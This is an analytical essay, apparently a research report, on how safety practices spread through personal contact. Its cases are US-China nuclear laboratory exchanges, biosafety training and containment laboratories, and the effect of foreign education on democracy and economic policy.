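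This request came about eight years before the period that Ding examines, and officials cited a legal objection. Twelve years later, the same treaty did not prevent the United States from working with Russia on warhead safety, so the law probably allowed more cooperation than the officials claimed. Describing a simple lock would also have required little contact between engineers. Agnew's story therefore suggests that the United States could refuse to share even simple safety technology.

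Visits continued through the 1980s and involved plenty of intelligence gathering as well as science. Three of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur in June 1990 had links to the analysis of foreign weapons. Yanliang Pan notes in *The Foreign Service Journal* that what visitors learned about the site's tunnels and geology helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Engineers on both sides had good reason to be careful about what they revealed.

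### From the 1994 authorization to the 1998 demonstration

Hecker first visited China in March 1994. The Soviet collapse had left Russian nuclear material poorly guarded, and he wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian center near Beijing, he found that safety and security practices were lax or nonexistent. In June he presented a proposal for cooperation to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy. The proposal noted that China kept its weapons safe mainly through operating procedures, with less protection built into the weapons.

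In a July 1994 letter, Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, authorized scientific contacts between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Prindle, who managed Sandia's part in the program, treats this letter as its start. Hecker objects that more than a decade of personal contact came first, and the visits he lists support this. Those contacts made the exchange possible, but it could not begin without government authorization.

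Before Hecker's next trip, Yang advised him not to mix the roles of scientist and official. As a scientist he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, but as an official he would have to go through the military. In October Hecker and four colleagues visited the academy's main site in Sichuan, in the same week that China was testing a nuclear weapon. Their hosts did not mention the test, but they were open about many subjects and said they would particularly like to work together on weapons safety.

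A committee from six government bodies oversaw the program. The State Department limited it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, partly because many officials in Washington feared espionage. Hecker writes that Los Alamos lost its close ties to the Chinese weapons scientists because these limits kept it from following up on the research they had discussed. The exchange was thus mostly about guarding material, which is less sensitive than the safety of warheads.

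After workshops in 1996 and 1997, the two sides prepared a joint demonstration at the atomic energy institute. They wanted to show Chinese officials how guards, sensors and records could work together to detect missing nuclear material quickly. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the material and the measuring instruments. The Americans provided entry controls, alarms and accounting software. Scientists from both countries worked together on the specifications and began a shared glossary, which the Chinese were still reviewing when Prindle wrote. The demonstration took place over a week in June 1998.

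Concerns about secrecy still limited cooperation after the engineers had been meeting for some time. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of ground tremors from mining, which would have made it easier to tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might have helped outsiders work out the power of past explosions. The weapons academy said the study was outside its field.

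An export control workshop in August 1997 went better. Eighteen academy scientists travelled 28 hours to hear how American laboratories advise their government on which technologies to restrict. One academy representative concluded that "the government has to listen to us". China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop cannot have prompted them, but it may have helped the scientists find a role in implementing them.

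### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In its report, finished in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on advanced American warheads. In March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at the laboratory, lost his job. The government held Lee in solitary confinement but never charged him with spying. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

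The suspicion had some basis. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and had probably used it to inform its own designs. But nobody has proved that the laboratory exchange was the source. A Chinese informant had given the CIA the main evidence in 1995, before the program's first workshop, though not before the visits that led to it. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), from Livermore, the third weapons laboratory, states that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. Livermore had an interest in saying so. The Jeremiah panel, which had less at stake, advised the government to weigh the value of the contacts before ending them.

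The exchange stopped anyway, because American agencies and Congress discouraged contact and the Chinese government cut off the laboratories for several years. In January 2004 Hu Side, the weapons scientist who had received Hecker's group in Sichuan, said he would like to resume the exchange. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency in charge of the American laboratories, could get agreement that the cooperation had been legal but not that it had been beneficial.

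Hu explained privately that the wording mattered so much because the Chinese public had believed the Cox Report. Even friends and relatives of the pioneers of China's weapons program now thought the pioneers had copied their work from America. No American administration wrote the letter. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the exchange to resume, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

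### What lasted

The civilian side of the cooperation lasted much longer. It began in 1984, when the Department of Energy started training Chinese specialists to measure and track nuclear material. By July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. Hecker credits this group with founding China's system of nuclear safeguards, which they first applied at the Qinshan and Daya Bay power plants. Their leader, Sun Zuxun, had earlier spent a year doing basic physics at Los Alamos.

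After the Cox Report, the atomic energy institute and the American laboratories held another demonstration in 2005, and the two countries improved security at sites holding radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2011 they agreed to build a training center for nuclear security near Beijing, with test facilities based largely on Sandia's. The center opened in 2016 and has trained people from across the Asia-Pacific. According to a Pacific Forum policy brief, the cooperation also included work on China's regulations and inspections, which can continue after the people who set them up have left.

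Civilian work probably survived mainly because it was less sensitive. It also had better legal protection, since a 1997 agreement on peaceful nuclear technology covered it, while the weapons laboratories' exchange was designated unofficial and relied on a few supporters in each capital. Curtis left the Department of Energy in 1997, and two years later the exchange had too little political support to withstand the scandal.

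It is uncertain how far safer habits spread to China's military sites, and Hecker gives two answers in his memoir. In one passage he says that the Americans are not sure how much the defense complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it. Later he says he believes the cooperation greatly enhanced security at all Chinese nuclear sites, since the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute. This second view is plausible, but neither Hecker nor anyone else has published inspection results that would confirm it.

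Hecker helped create the exchange, and most of the others who have described its benefits also worked on it. They know things that outsiders can't, but they are unlikely to judge their own work a failure. In *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, Brandt and Hecker (2023) acknowledge that success is hard to measure. They organized six workshops between 2014 and 2019 at which Chinese and American experts discussed nuclear terrorism and North Korea. They cite strong attendance and their Chinese colleagues' wish to continue as signs that the workshops went well. These suggest a good relationship, but they don't show whether any facility changed its practices.

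Trade also gave China strong reasons to improve. Pan writes that Chinese specialists came home from American training, took senior posts and introduced American practices. But Pan reports that in 1996 Washington demanded tighter export controls before it would let American companies sell nuclear technology to China. For export controls at least, the specialists may mainly have contributed the skills to carry out a change their government had already decided to make.

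Contact between weapons scientists doesn't necessarily spread safety methods. China's weapons academy began working with Russian weapons institutes in 1992 and was still doing so in 2020. Hecker finds that they worked mainly on science relevant to weapons. Many kinds of technical training carry the same risk of spreading weapons-related knowledge.

### Engineers or politics

China in the 1990s fits Ding's theory less neatly than the table suggests. Los Alamos had been in contact with Chinese weapons scientists since about 1980, but its exchange with the Russian weapons laboratories began only in 1992, so China should have had the advantage if years of acquaintance were decisive. In Ding's favor, most of the Chinese contacts were tours and talks, whereas American and Soviet scientists had already measured nuclear tests together in 1988, which is much closer to what sharing a complex safety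 method requires.

But Russia also differed from China politically. Its government was in turmoil and short of money, and the United States was paying to secure its weapons and material. According to Prindle, the Chinese program was far smaller and sent no money to China. American officials feared that Russia would lose control of its warheads and that China would spy, and that difference alone could have produced both outcomes. Politics explains the 1962 case least well, since the Soviet Union was hostile then. The method in that case was simple. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) nonetheless uses the coded locks as a precedent for cooperation on AI.

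### The 2026 dialogue

Official cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security has since broken down. The United States restricted civilian nuclear exports to China in 2018, and the Stanford workshops stopped with the Covid pandemic. The main remaining channel is an unofficial dialogue that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, has held with two Chinese organizations several times since 2018. NTI (2026) reports that the latest meeting took place on July 28 and 29, 2026, at the training center the two countries built together.

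The experts discussed small reactors, attacks on nuclear plants in wartime, and the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear security. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, writes that they agreed humans should stay involved in every decision that AI informs at a nuclear facility. They also wanted countries with growing nuclear programs to make AI safety training a priority. Both delegations said that militaries should never strike nuclear facilities.

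The State Nuclear Security Technology Center, one of the Chinese hosts, runs the training center and could add such ideas to its courses without waiting for an agreement with Washington. The meeting did not restart work on warhead safety, which Chinese weapons scientists had requested in 1994.

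## How biosafety practices spread between laboratories

Biologists have had far more freedom to share safety methods than American and Chinese weapons engineers, who could do so only when their governments allowed it. Biologists publish their methods and train one another's students, and thousands of hospitals and universities handle microbes that can infect staff. Biosafety, the practice of preventing accidental infection by such microbes or their accidental release, has therefore had many chances to spread through people. A few organizations have tried to measure whether it did.

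### Asilomar and the national guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Many of them were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until an international meeting could discuss the risks. The leading laboratories did so, although no law required it.

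The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. The participants were mostly scientists, with some lawyers, physicians and journalists. They replaced the pause with graded precautions based on two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists had good reason to settle the matter themselves. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the new methods promised "to revolutionize the practice of molecular biology", and a long pause or a strict law would have delayed that.

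The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, convened an advisory committee the day after the Asilomar conference closed and issued guidelines in June 1976. The British government had already set up a committee under Lord Ashby in response to Berg's letter, and it reported a month before the conference. A second committee set out British rules in the Williams Report, published in August 1976. The letter therefore probably did more than the conference to prompt Britain to act.

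The American and British guidelines both followed the Asilomar principles, but the American rules relied more on weakened bacteria and the British ones more on sealed rooms and equipment. Britain also set up a national committee, which included trade unionists, to review each proposed experiment. The NIH could enforce the American guidelines only by withholding grants, so they did not bind private companies. From 1978, British law required any laboratory planning such experiments to notify the authorities.

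The European Molecular Biology Organization, a society of leading biologists, compared the British and American guidelines in detail and left each of the other European countries to choose between them, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In the autumn of 1976 the European Science Foundation, an association of research funders, recommended the British guidelines. West Germany nevertheless based its 1978 guidelines largely on the American ones. In January 1977 the foundation created a liaison committee that included members from the NIH and Canada's Medical Research Council, so experts on both sides of the Atlantic could keep exchanging information.

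Asilomar is good evidence that personal contact can bring a norm to a country before any treaty does. Scientists raised the question, agreed on an answer and advised the bodies that wrote the rules. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, contrast the meeting with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. Governments negotiated the convention, and many working biologists know little about it. The NIH guidelines were also easier to change than a treaty. The agency relaxed them several times from 1978 onward, as experience suggested that the first estimates of risk had been too high.

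But scientists had advantages that other professions may lack. Most of the early work depended on public grants, so biologists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their funding. Officials also had political reasons to act. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how people in West Germany and the United States already associated genetic engineering with plans to redesign human beings. Countries that took up the issue later could adopt existing guidelines, even if they had sent no one to the conference in California.

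### Four levels of evidence about training

From 1983 the World Health Organization published a laboratory biosafety manual, so a laboratory anywhere could read what it ought to do. Donors pay for training because reading a manual often isn't enough. To judge whether a course worked, many of them use a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in training, proposed in 1959. It has four levels:

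- reaction: whether trainees liked the course and found it useful;
- learning: whether they know or can do more at the end than at the start;
- behavior: whether they work differently once they are back at their jobs;
- results: whether their institution or country is better off, for example because fewer staff catch infections.

A course on spills could do well on the first two levels and fail on the others if trainees enjoy it and pass the test but return to a laboratory with no disinfectant.

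Results are the hardest level to measure because laboratory infections are rare. If 100 laboratories usually have ten infections a year between them and have five in the year after a course, the course may not be the cause, because numbers this small often vary that much by chance. Training may also make staff more willing to report accidents, so recorded accidents can go up while the laboratory gets safer.

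*The GIBACHT fellowship* (Mertens, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes the German government's main biosafety fellowship, a one-year program for public health professionals from Africa, the Middle East and South and Central Asia. Fellows spend about 250 hours on online modules and three workshops, which normally take place in Hamburg, Berlin and Kampala. Each cohort also writes case studies, such as an imaginary outbreak for a class to work through, which fellows then teach in their home countries. By the end of the seventh cohort, 109 fellows from 26 countries had taken part.

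Fellows rated the content 4.63 out of 5, and more than 85 percent knew more after the workshops than before. To assess behavior, the organizers rely on fellows' reports of the training they ran at their own institutions, and they acknowledge that these reports are not strictly objective. The reports show that fellows taught others, as the program requires, but not that anyone handles samples more safely. The organizers had not yet measured results when they published their account, though they planned a study.

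This pattern is common. In *Education and Security*, Mancini (2016) applied the same four levels to courses in a range of countries on preventing the deliberate spread of disease, and found little evidence about their effects on behavior or risk. By contrast, a review of 22 studies of workplace safety training in general found strong evidence that it changes what workers do, but not enough to say whether it improves their health.

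### What trainees in Africa reported

The African Center for Integrated Laboratory Training, in Johannesburg, provides the most detailed evidence on behavior. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American government's AIDS program and South Africa's laboratory service founded it to train staff who test for HIV and tuberculosis. Between 2008 and 2014 it gave a five-day biosafety course 20 times, to 402 people. The course prepared participants to train others, so they took the materials home to adapt and teach.

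In 2015, the evaluators sent all 402 course participants a questionnaire about safety practices at their workplaces in the six months before and after the course. Shrivastava, Stevens and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program*, report 81 usable replies from 22 countries. The share of positive answers rose from 50 percent before the course to 84 percent after it.

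The rise of 34 percentage points is large but hard to trust because of how the evaluators collected and analyzed the answers. Some respondents had to recall conditions from seven years earlier. They knew which answer would please the people who had trained them, and nobody visited their laboratories to check. Seventy percent of respondents were managers, who were in effect assessing their own work. The evaluators also counted "not applicable" as a positive answer and ran no statistical tests. Most of the evaluators worked for the CDC, which had helped to found the center.

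The missing replies are a bigger problem. If the 321 trainees without usable replies had changed nothing, the average gain across all 402 would be about 7 points. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since many of them had lost access to the email addresses the evaluators used. But people with a success to describe are more likely to fill in a questionnaire. Only one of the 81 trainees who gave usable replies had changed jobs since the course, which suggests that the survey missed most of those who had.

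Other donors were working in the same countries. *Leveraging gains from African Center for Integrated Laboratory Training*, an earlier evaluation of all the center's courses, acknowledges that international partners were giving money, expertise and training at the same time. In 2011, for instance, the World Bank began paying for laboratory accreditation in East Africa. Without a comparison group of similar laboratories that sent nobody to Johannesburg, it is impossible to separate the effect of the course from the effects of this other support.

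### Whether national rules and accreditation helped

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that accredited laboratories and those in countries with national safety rules improved more. If so, training would work best alongside formal rules, which matters when comparing the influence of people with that of treaties and laws. But their figures are more mixed. The last column of the table below shows how much of the gap to 100 percent each group closed.

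| Respondents | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of national rules (68) | 53% | 86% | 33 | 70% |
| Unaware of national rules (13) | 31% | 70% | 39 | 57% |
| In accredited laboratories | 67% | 93% | 26 | 79% |
| In non-accredited laboratories | 40% | 78% | 38 | 63% |
| Had money for safety before the course | 63% | 87% | 24 | 65% |
| Got money after the course | 15% | 86% | 71 | 84% |
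| Never got money | 13% | 53% | 40 | 46% |

Respondents who did not know of any national rules gained more points than those who did, though they ended lower. The same was true of laboratories without accreditation compared with accredited ones. The claim that rules and accreditation went with greater improvement therefore fails on both measures the evaluators set out to use (the change in points and the change relative to the starting level). It holds only when improvement is measured as a share of the possible gain, which arguably suits laboratories that started high and had little room to improve. The group unaware of national rules had 13 people, so a few different answers could change the results.

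The comparison also does not test the effect of national rules, because it groups people by whether they knew of rules, and two trainees from the same country could be in different groups. A manager who knows the law probably already works in a better-run laboratory.

Money made a clearer difference. Forty respondents named funding as an obstacle, and 17 named lack of management support. Motivation was much less of a problem, since 85 percent of those who answered said they were highly or very highly motivated to apply what they had learned. Yet 41 percent said resources were available a quarter of the time or never. These respondents seem to have accepted the norm without being able to follow it.

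The table overstates the effect of money on safety practice. The score included a question about whether the institution provided resources for safety, so a laboratory that found money after the course improved its score automatically. Money and better practice may also have had the same cause, such as a new director who cared about safety. Or the trainees may have persuaded their managers to pay, which was one of the aims of the course.

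Kenya and Uganda offer more concrete signs of a lasting effect. After sending staff to Johannesburg, Kenya's health ministry set up a biosafety unit at the national laboratories, and the unit trained instructors for annual refresher courses. In Uganda, which had eight disease outbreaks in 2017 and 2018, the ministry had graduates teach others how to collect and test samples safely. CDC officers in the two countries supplied these accounts and co-wrote the study, but outsiders could at least check whether the unit and the refresher courses exist.

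The center closed in 2016, and in 2023 Shrivastava and colleagues reported that no continent-wide program had replaced it. As of 2026, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's public health agency, has a certification program for biosafety professionals. Certification is better evidence of learning than a questionnaire, because an examiner judges the candidate. It is weaker evidence of behavior, unless someone also visits the candidate's laboratory.

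### Training trainers in Pakistan

Pakistan has tried to spread biosafety practice by selecting its trainers in stages. *A Cross-Sectional Survey to Assess Biorisk Management System* (Muhammad, Sarwar and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that the Pakistan Biological Safety Association has worked on with the Fogarty International Center, part of the NIH, since 2014. Sixty professionals take a basic course. The best of them take a five-day course in how to teach, and the best of that group attend an intensive practical workshop and become master trainers. Every participant is supposed to teach at least seven other people and report back.

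If all sixty participants each taught seven people, the program would reach another 420 while teaching only sixty directly. This is the main attraction of training trainers, but errors can spread in the same way. Selecting participants in stages reduces that risk somewhat, though those who never reach the later stages are also expected to teach.

Muhammad and colleagues also surveyed 30 laboratories in the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in late 2016 and compared the 11 diagnostic ones with a survey from 2012. All eight practices that appeared in both surveys had become more common. For example, five of the 11 diagnostic laboratories (45 percent) had special containers for needles and other sharp waste, up from 11 percent in 2012. However, the sample was small, and the researchers recruited whoever was convenient to reach. They credit the improvement to the many national and international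 organizations working in Pakistan, so it is weak evidence for the effect of any one program.

The 2016 answers do show which practices had caught on. More than 90 percent of the laboratories banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, and 90 percent banned eating and drinking in work areas. Only 30 percent had a vaccination program, 27 percent used face shields and 17 percent had an eyewash station. Habits that cost nothing were nearly universal, while equipment and services were often missing. Biosafety cabinets were an exception. Although they are expensive, 80 percent of the laboratories used them for work that could produce infectious droplets. The pattern broadly agrees with what the African trainees said about money.

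Laboratories can do worse on inspections than on questionnaires. In Thailand, assessors checked 33 rooms in veterinary laboratories against an American biosafety standard, and 16 passed in March 2019, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries*. The laboratories had nominated the rooms themselves, so they presumably expected them to do well. Some of the rooms that failed needed only small corrections, but many needed major changes to the building or to working practices, and large renovation budgets were hard to get approved.

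### The maximum-containment laboratory in Wuhan

Courses of a week or two cannot prepare people to work with the most dangerous microbes. Biosafety level 4, the highest of four, is for microbes such as the Ebola virus, which often kill and usually have no treatment. Staff at this level wear sealed suits fed by air hoses and leave through a chemical shower. Using a needle or restraining an animal in such a suit takes practice, ideally alongside someone who has done it for years.

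When China decided to build its first level 4 laboratory, after the SARS epidemic of 2003, it had nobody at home with experience of such laboratories. It signed an agreement with France in 2004 and worked with a laboratory in Lyon on the project, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute sent staff abroad to train during construction, which finished in January 2015. *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that four went to Lyon, two to Galveston in Texas and one to Geelong in Australia.

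These seven people became the main instructors of a course that the institute set up in 2017. Applicants must already have experience at a lower biosafety level. They attend lectures and must score above 90 percent on an examination to continue. They then practice in a mock laboratory with real suits, cabinets and alarms but no microbes. After that, they work under a mentor in the real laboratory for a set number of hours and entries, and the mentor recommends whether they are ready to enter alone. Only staff with the highest of three grades may teach others.

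The course shows how tacit knowledge can move between countries. A few people learned by doing the work abroad, then built a program to teach others the same way. It is stronger than most training of trainers because a mentor watches each trainee at work instead of asking later what has changed. However, Xia and colleagues work at the institute, and they describe how the course is organized but give no figures on accidents or on how many trainees passed.

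American officials looked at the laboratory as it was about to start work. In a January 2018 cable to Washington, *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018), the U.S. Embassy in Beijing reported "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators" needed to run it safely. According to the cable, the Galveston laboratory was helping to train technicians, and the institute would welcome more help from American and international organizations as it wrote its procedures and courses.

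An American health official had toured the building a few months earlier. Chen's *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory* records that a technician guiding the tour said the staff had to learn everything from zero and relied on colleagues who had worked in such laboratories abroad. The cable repeats so many details from this visit that the two documents probably should not count as independent evidence. They are still useful because the technician described the same dependence on foreign-trained colleagues that Xia and colleagues did.

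Chen wrote that the French laboratory did not provide training in laboratory operations, but Xia and colleagues list four people who trained there. Both accounts could be true if the French training happened during construction and had stopped by the time Chen visited. Chen may also have misunderstood.

The cable's contents leaked in 2020, and members of the Trump administration and Congress used them to support unproven allegations that the coronavirus may have escaped from the institute, as CNN (2020) reported. The State Department released the cable itself that July, after *The Washington Post* sued. A shortage of trained staff in January 2018 does not establish whether Covid-19 came from the institute.

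Other Chinese laboratories had similar shortages. Yuan (2019), in *Current status and future challenges of high-level biosafety laboratories in China*, wrote that most of the country's high-level laboratories lacked specialist biosafety managers and engineers, and that some filled these roles with part-time researchers. Yuan estimated that a laboratory needs 5 to 10 percent of its construction cost each year to operate, but some level 3 laboratories had no operating money or almost none. This account is more credible than most self-assessments because Yuan was in charge of the Wuhan laboratory and had little to gain from exaggerating such problems. Specialists are also scarce in other countries. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* describes a critical lack of containment engineers, especially in developing countries, and little internationally recognized training for biosafety professionals.

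China has since trained more of its own people. In August 2023, the China CDC, the national public health agency, held a course for 48 people, an average of two from each of 24 institutions with high-level laboratories. China had planned to have five to seven level 4 laboratories by 2025.

### Laboratories that donors funded and left

Many poorer countries got their containment laboratories from foreign donors, some of whom paid for the building but did not support the laboratory afterward. In June 2018, the US National Academies brought 21 people from 19 organizations to Amsterdam to discuss what had gone wrong and what donors should expect of one another. *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts* (Sharples and Lowenthal, 2019) records the discussion. Its lessons are individual opinions, since the participants did not have to agree, but they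 came from people who had funded or worked on such projects.

Donors did not know how many laboratories they had built together. The organizers compiled a partial list for the meeting, and it included 44 level 3 laboratories in India, where a director of laboratories had recently mapped only 16. One participant said that governments tend to ask for a level 4 laboratory first and, when the donor refuses, for a level 3. The level number had become a kind of brand, and countries sometimes ended up with an expensive building they could not keep working as designed. Participants in the National Academies workshop put the cost of level 3 laboratories in Zambia and Ethiopia at $35 million. By Yuan's estimate, a laboratory at that price would cost $1.75 million to $3.5 million a year to run, so its operating costs would match the donor's construction costs within 10 to 20 years.

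Several workshop participants wanted donors to give a country only the level of laboratory it needs and can maintain. In poor countries, staff often handle dangerous microbes in whatever laboratory is available, including level 1 laboratories with no special containment. Donors who want to reduce infections may therefore achieve more by improving habits and basic equipment in many ordinary laboratories than by funding one advanced building. The workshop produced no figures to test this.

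Laboratories can also lose experienced staff to better jobs elsewhere. Participants suggested promotion paths, internships and ties with local universities to keep or replace them. They also recommended that funding agreements specify who will supply power, water and maintenance. They thought some staff should train in the donor's country, where they can experience a whole working laboratory, including its culture. The National Academies proceedings conclude that donors cannot build a laboratory and then leave, assuming it will be safe without further effort.

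Kazakhstan has received both a laboratory and training from abroad. The United States built a level 3 laboratory in Almaty and handed it over to the Kazakh government in September 2018, and several countries helped train the staff. Germany focused mostly on training. *Eight Years of Collaboration on Biosafety and Biosecurity Issues* (Peintner, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the German program ran workshops for 240 technicians and scientists and supported four doctoral students, who studied partly in Munich and did their research at home. The two who had finished by then had permanent jobs at their home institutions and were training others. Peintner and colleagues helped run the program and naturally speak well of it, but they also acknowledge problems with language and frequent staff changes on both sides.

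Kazakh law prevented the project from sending biological samples abroad, so the German team could not check unclear results in its own laboratory. Local scientists had to do everything themselves, from catching ticks to analyzing the results, and Peintner and colleagues found that this increased the scientists' motivation. Donors in other countries could write a similar condition into their agreements, because staff who send difficult samples abroad get little practice in handling them.

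## What students and migrants bring home

A student earning a degree abroad spends years, far longer than most biosafety courses last, living among people whose habits a funder may hope to spread. Governments have long paid for foreign study partly for this reason. By 2006 the American government's Fulbright Program had paid for more than 158,000 foreigners to study in the United States (Spilimbergo 2006, *Foreign Students and Democracy*). The Soviet Union founded a university in Moscow in 1960 to prepare future socialist leaders for Africa, Asia and Latin America.

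Researchers have far more data on foreign students than on biosafety trainees, but they have mostly used it to study democracy and economic policy. Democracy scores go back decades and cover almost every country, unlike any measure of laboratory safety. The findings therefore apply to safety norms only by analogy, and the analogy is much closer in some studies than in others.

### Where students go and what happens at home

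The best-known study is *Democracy and Foreign Education* (2009) by Antonio Spilimbergo, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It uses United Nations records of how many students from each country attended university in each other country. The records begin in 1950 for a few host countries and in 1960 for almost all the others.

Spilimbergo used these records to calculate two numbers for each country and year. S is the number of students abroad divided by the home population. H is the average democracy score, from 0 to 1, of the countries where they study, weighted by how many of the students each country hosts. If a country has 1,000 students abroad, 700 in full democracies and 300 in complete dictatorships, its H is 0.7.

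The equation then relates a country's own democracy score, D, to conditions five years earlier:

D(t) = α × D(t−5) + γ × S(t−5) + δ × H(t−5) + θ × S(t−5) × H(t−5) + country effect + year effect + error

The coefficient α measures how much of a country's past democracy persists. The coefficient γ measures how later democracy varies with the number of students abroad, and δ measures how it varies with how democratic their host countries are. The coefficient θ measures whether extra students go with a bigger change in later democracy when their host countries are more democratic. The country effect removes fixed traits of a country, such as its language or colonial past, and the year effect removes worldwide trends.

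In the example above, suppose that 200 of the 300 students in dictatorships move to democracies, raising H from 0.7 to 0.9. Spilimbergo's 2008 appendix reports results for Polity, one of the study's three democracy indexes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A one-point rise in H is associated with a gain of about 0.31 to 0.45 in the home country's score five years later, depending on which other variables the equation includes. The students' move would therefore be associated with a gain of 0.06 to 0.09, or only about 0.02 with simpler statistical methods.

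The appendix also counts students in democracies and students in other countries separately. One more student studying in a democracy per 1,000 people at home is associated with a gain of about 0.03 on Polity and 0.04 on a stricter index, which treats a country as democratic only once a ruling party has lost power. One more student per 1,000 in an undemocratic country is associated with a loss of about 0.05 on the stricter index and no clear change on Polity. An increase of one student per 1,000 would be large, since the figures imply that the average country had fewer than one student abroad per 1,000 people.

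The benefit came only with study in democracies. This suggests that students pick up what their hosts actually do, so a laboratory that cuts corners may struggle to teach safety. The pattern has some terrible exceptions, such as Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, who studied in France from 1949 to 1952.

It is much harder to show that the students caused the change. In the early 1980s, about five years before democracy returned to Chile, Chilean students began to choose more democratic countries. They may have helped bring democracy back, or they may have gone because they could see that the dictatorship was weakening. Spilimbergo checked whether democracy at home predicted where students went. On two indexes it didn't, and on the third it did slightly, though the equation for this test failed one of the standard checks. The main result held when Spilimbergo controlled for income and for trade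 with democracies. But the country effect doesn't account for things that change over time, such as a reform movement that sends students to the West and later wins power, and Spilimbergo concedes that something like this could have affected the result.

The link also weakened in data from after 1985, when the democracy of the host countries no longer clearly predicted democracy at home on two of the three indexes. This may be because the host countries had come to differ less. Between 1970 and 1990, almost a tenth of all foreign students were in the Soviet bloc, and after it collapsed, fewer places offered a thoroughly undemocratic education.

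### Leaders with foreign degrees

Students abroad are a tiny share of any population, so if they change a country, they probably do so from powerful positions. Political scientists have tested this by studying heads of government. In *Say You're Leading a Country. Does Having a Western Education Matter?*, Krcmaric and Gift (2015) describe data on more than 500 leaders of developing countries who held power for at least three years. Those who had studied in the West were about four times as likely to preside over a transition to democracy as other leaders who took over in similar circumstances. In *The Return of the Prodigy Son*, Mercier found a similar pattern among 932 leaders between 1960 and 2004, mainly in countries that started with little democracy. The leaders' level of education and profession did not explain this pattern.

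A country that is ready for reform may be more likely to choose a Western-educated leader, which would create a selection effect. Krcmaric and Gift therefore looked separately at leaders who took over because their predecessor had died of natural causes, when the timing had nothing to do with reform. Western-educated leaders were still more likely to democratize. This doesn't rule out a selection effect, because the ruling party or family still chooses the successor, and reformers may choose someone with a foreign degree. The pattern can also fail completely, as it did in Syria. Bashar al-Assad, who had received part of his medical training in Britain, became president when his father died in 2000. Some observers expected him to open up the country, but he did not.

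Leaders who studied abroad may also have to prove they are not too foreign. Dreher and Yu (2016), in *The Alma Mater effect*, compared the education of 831 leaders with how their countries voted at the United Nations between 1975 and 2011. Countries whose leaders had studied abroad voted less often with the leader's host country, but more often with other countries that shared the host's political goals. They voted with the host even less often around elections, when a leader most needs to look loyal. Dreher and Yu conclude that the leaders absorbed their hosts' values but had to avoid being seen to side with the host countries.

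A returning engineer could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If colleagues think of a safety test as American, an engineer with an American degree may be the wrong person to propose it. That engineer might do better to cite an international standard or a third country that uses the test.

### Economists who changed financial rules

Officials' decisions about whether investors can move money freely in and out of a country are a closer parallel to laboratory procedures than democracy is. Like safety practices, these decisions are technical matters that specialists argue about and most voters never notice. Many governments in poorer countries restricted such movements of money in the 1970s and had lifted the restrictions by the late 1990s.

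The political scientist Jeffrey Chwieroth coded the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers in 29 emerging markets for the years 1977 to 1999. In *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets* (2007), Chwieroth argues that governments were more likely to remove restrictions on capital flows when a coherent team of economists with free-market training had formed in office. A team matters because officials who learned the same economics can divide up the work and support one another against the rest of the government, whereas a lone finance minister with unusual ideas has to persuade a ministry. Haas's account of expert networks predicts much the same thing.

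A government that already wanted to loosen capital controls might have hired economists who agreed. Chwieroth addressed this by also studying whether governments appointed these economists to reassure investors, for political reasons or because of economic conditions. This helps, but a government's private intentions are hard to observe, and any method that relies on recorded conditions will miss some of them.

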